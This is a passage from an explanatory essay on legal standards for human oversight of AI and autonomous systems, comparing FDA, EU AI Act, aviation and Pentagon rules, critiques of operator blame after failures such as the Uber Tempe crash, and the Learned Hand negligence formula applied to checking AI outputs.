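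The directive sets no fixed level of understanding, since what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It relies on realistic testing, training and approval by senior officials, who must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

The Pentagon does not require the senior review for some defensive weapons, including operator-supervised systems that protect crewed bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle alone. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this description. The FDA regulates software more strictly when a decision is urgent, but the Pentagon exempts these weapons because a crew that cannot fire in time may be killed. However, their operators have the least time to use whatever they know, and Hawley doubted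 that training could prepare them.

### Adequate or superior understanding

| Rule | Who must understand what | How it is checked | What happens if nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision-support exemption | Health professionals: the basis of each recommendation | Developers compare their software with the FDA's criteria | The FDA regulates the software as a device |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers: the system's relevant capacities and limitations | Providers assess the system, and deployers choose competent people | The provider cannot comply and should not sell it for high-risk use |
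| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff: AI in general, as it relates to their work | Authorities can ask what measures the organisation took | The article sets no minimum level |
| European type rating | Pilots: the aircraft's systems and procedures | Examiners set a written examination, a skill test and yearly checks | The pilot may not fly that type |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators and commanders: the weapon's functions and limits | The military tests the weapon, trains its users and holds senior reviews | Officials can refuse approval, unless the review is waived or does not apply |

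These rules require understanding that is sufficient or appropriate for the person's role. None requires the person to understand the system better than it does, so the standard, at least in its task version, is stricter than the law in medicine, aviation and defence.

Some provisions come closer to the task version than others. Criterion 4 assumes a doctor who could decide using her own judgement, and pilots must be able to fly without the autopilot. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm most biometric identifications, such as a match between a face and a police photograph, before anyone acts on them. These people have to do the task themselves, but they may be less accurate than the system.

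### Who is blamed when oversight fails

Critics argue that even adequate understanding is often out of reach, and that laws which assume it can shift blame to people who could not have prevented the harm. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge". A related term is "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the company, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

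Htin's main example is the Uber crash in Tempe. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The case only partly supports the argument, because the driver would have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. But Uber had made it harder for her to stay attentive by removing the second person from the car.

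Another of his examples fits the criticism better. Suppose a hospital buys a program because it detects tumours from patterns that no doctor can see. If the hospital then makes a doctor responsible for verifying each result, it has given her a task she cannot perform. Social workers who use prediction tools face a similar problem. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the tool and a child is harmed, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

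Defenders of mandatory oversight can reply that the AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. The provider has to make the system possible to oversee, and the deployer has to choose competent people and give them authority. A hospital that assigned a doctor an impossible check would arguably be breaking the rule. But the Act does not stop a prosecutor or a patient's lawyer from pursuing the doctor under other laws.

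A further reply is that no one person needs all the knowledge that the standard would require of a single expert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that an organisation divides among several people. In its example, a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Radiologists review the program's findings for each patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for changes in the program's performance. Developers can retrain the program when a pattern of errors appears, and compliance officers can order them to do so.

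Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. An overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the means to act on it. Dividing the work also helps least in emergencies. A later audit may protect future patients, but only someone watching at the time could have saved the pedestrian in Tempe.

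After an accident, a court may have to decide whether somebody was negligent. American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose one output in 2,000 is dangerously wrong and each such error causes $500,000 of harm. The expected loss is $250 per output. If a check costs $60 of a doctor's time and would catch every error, skipping it is negligent.

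The result depends on how many errors the doctor catches. If the doctor catches 60 per cent, the check prevents $150 of expected harm and is still worth its cost. At 10 per cent, it prevents only $25, so a hospital that skipped it would not be negligent under the formula. Htin says that for tumours only the program can detect, the burden of checking approaches infinity. It is simpler to say that the check would prevent almost no harm, which leads to the same conclusion. To apply the formula properly, a court would need to know what share of errors operators catch, but neither the FDA's exemption nor the AI Act requires anyone to measure this.

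Htin wants to keep negligence law but specify more precisely what companies must do. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can manage and train operators on the system's failures as well as its normal use. They might, for instance, require a judge to write down her own reasoning before she sees a risk score, which the flat-pricing experiments support. Htin would also make it a breach of duty to use an opaque system in high-stakes work without aids such as saliency maps and displays of uncertainty. The evidence for these aids is weaker, since saliency maps barely helped the neurosurgeons and GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

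Htin proposes that courts presume a developer negligent whenever its system causes harm that nobody can explain. The victim would not have to find the fault inside a neural network. A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Texas already protects developers who follow this framework. The proposal would move some of the blame from operators to developers, who know more about the system. But a developer could document every step of a risk management process and still sell a tool whose errors no doctor can catch, and the victim could then lose the case.
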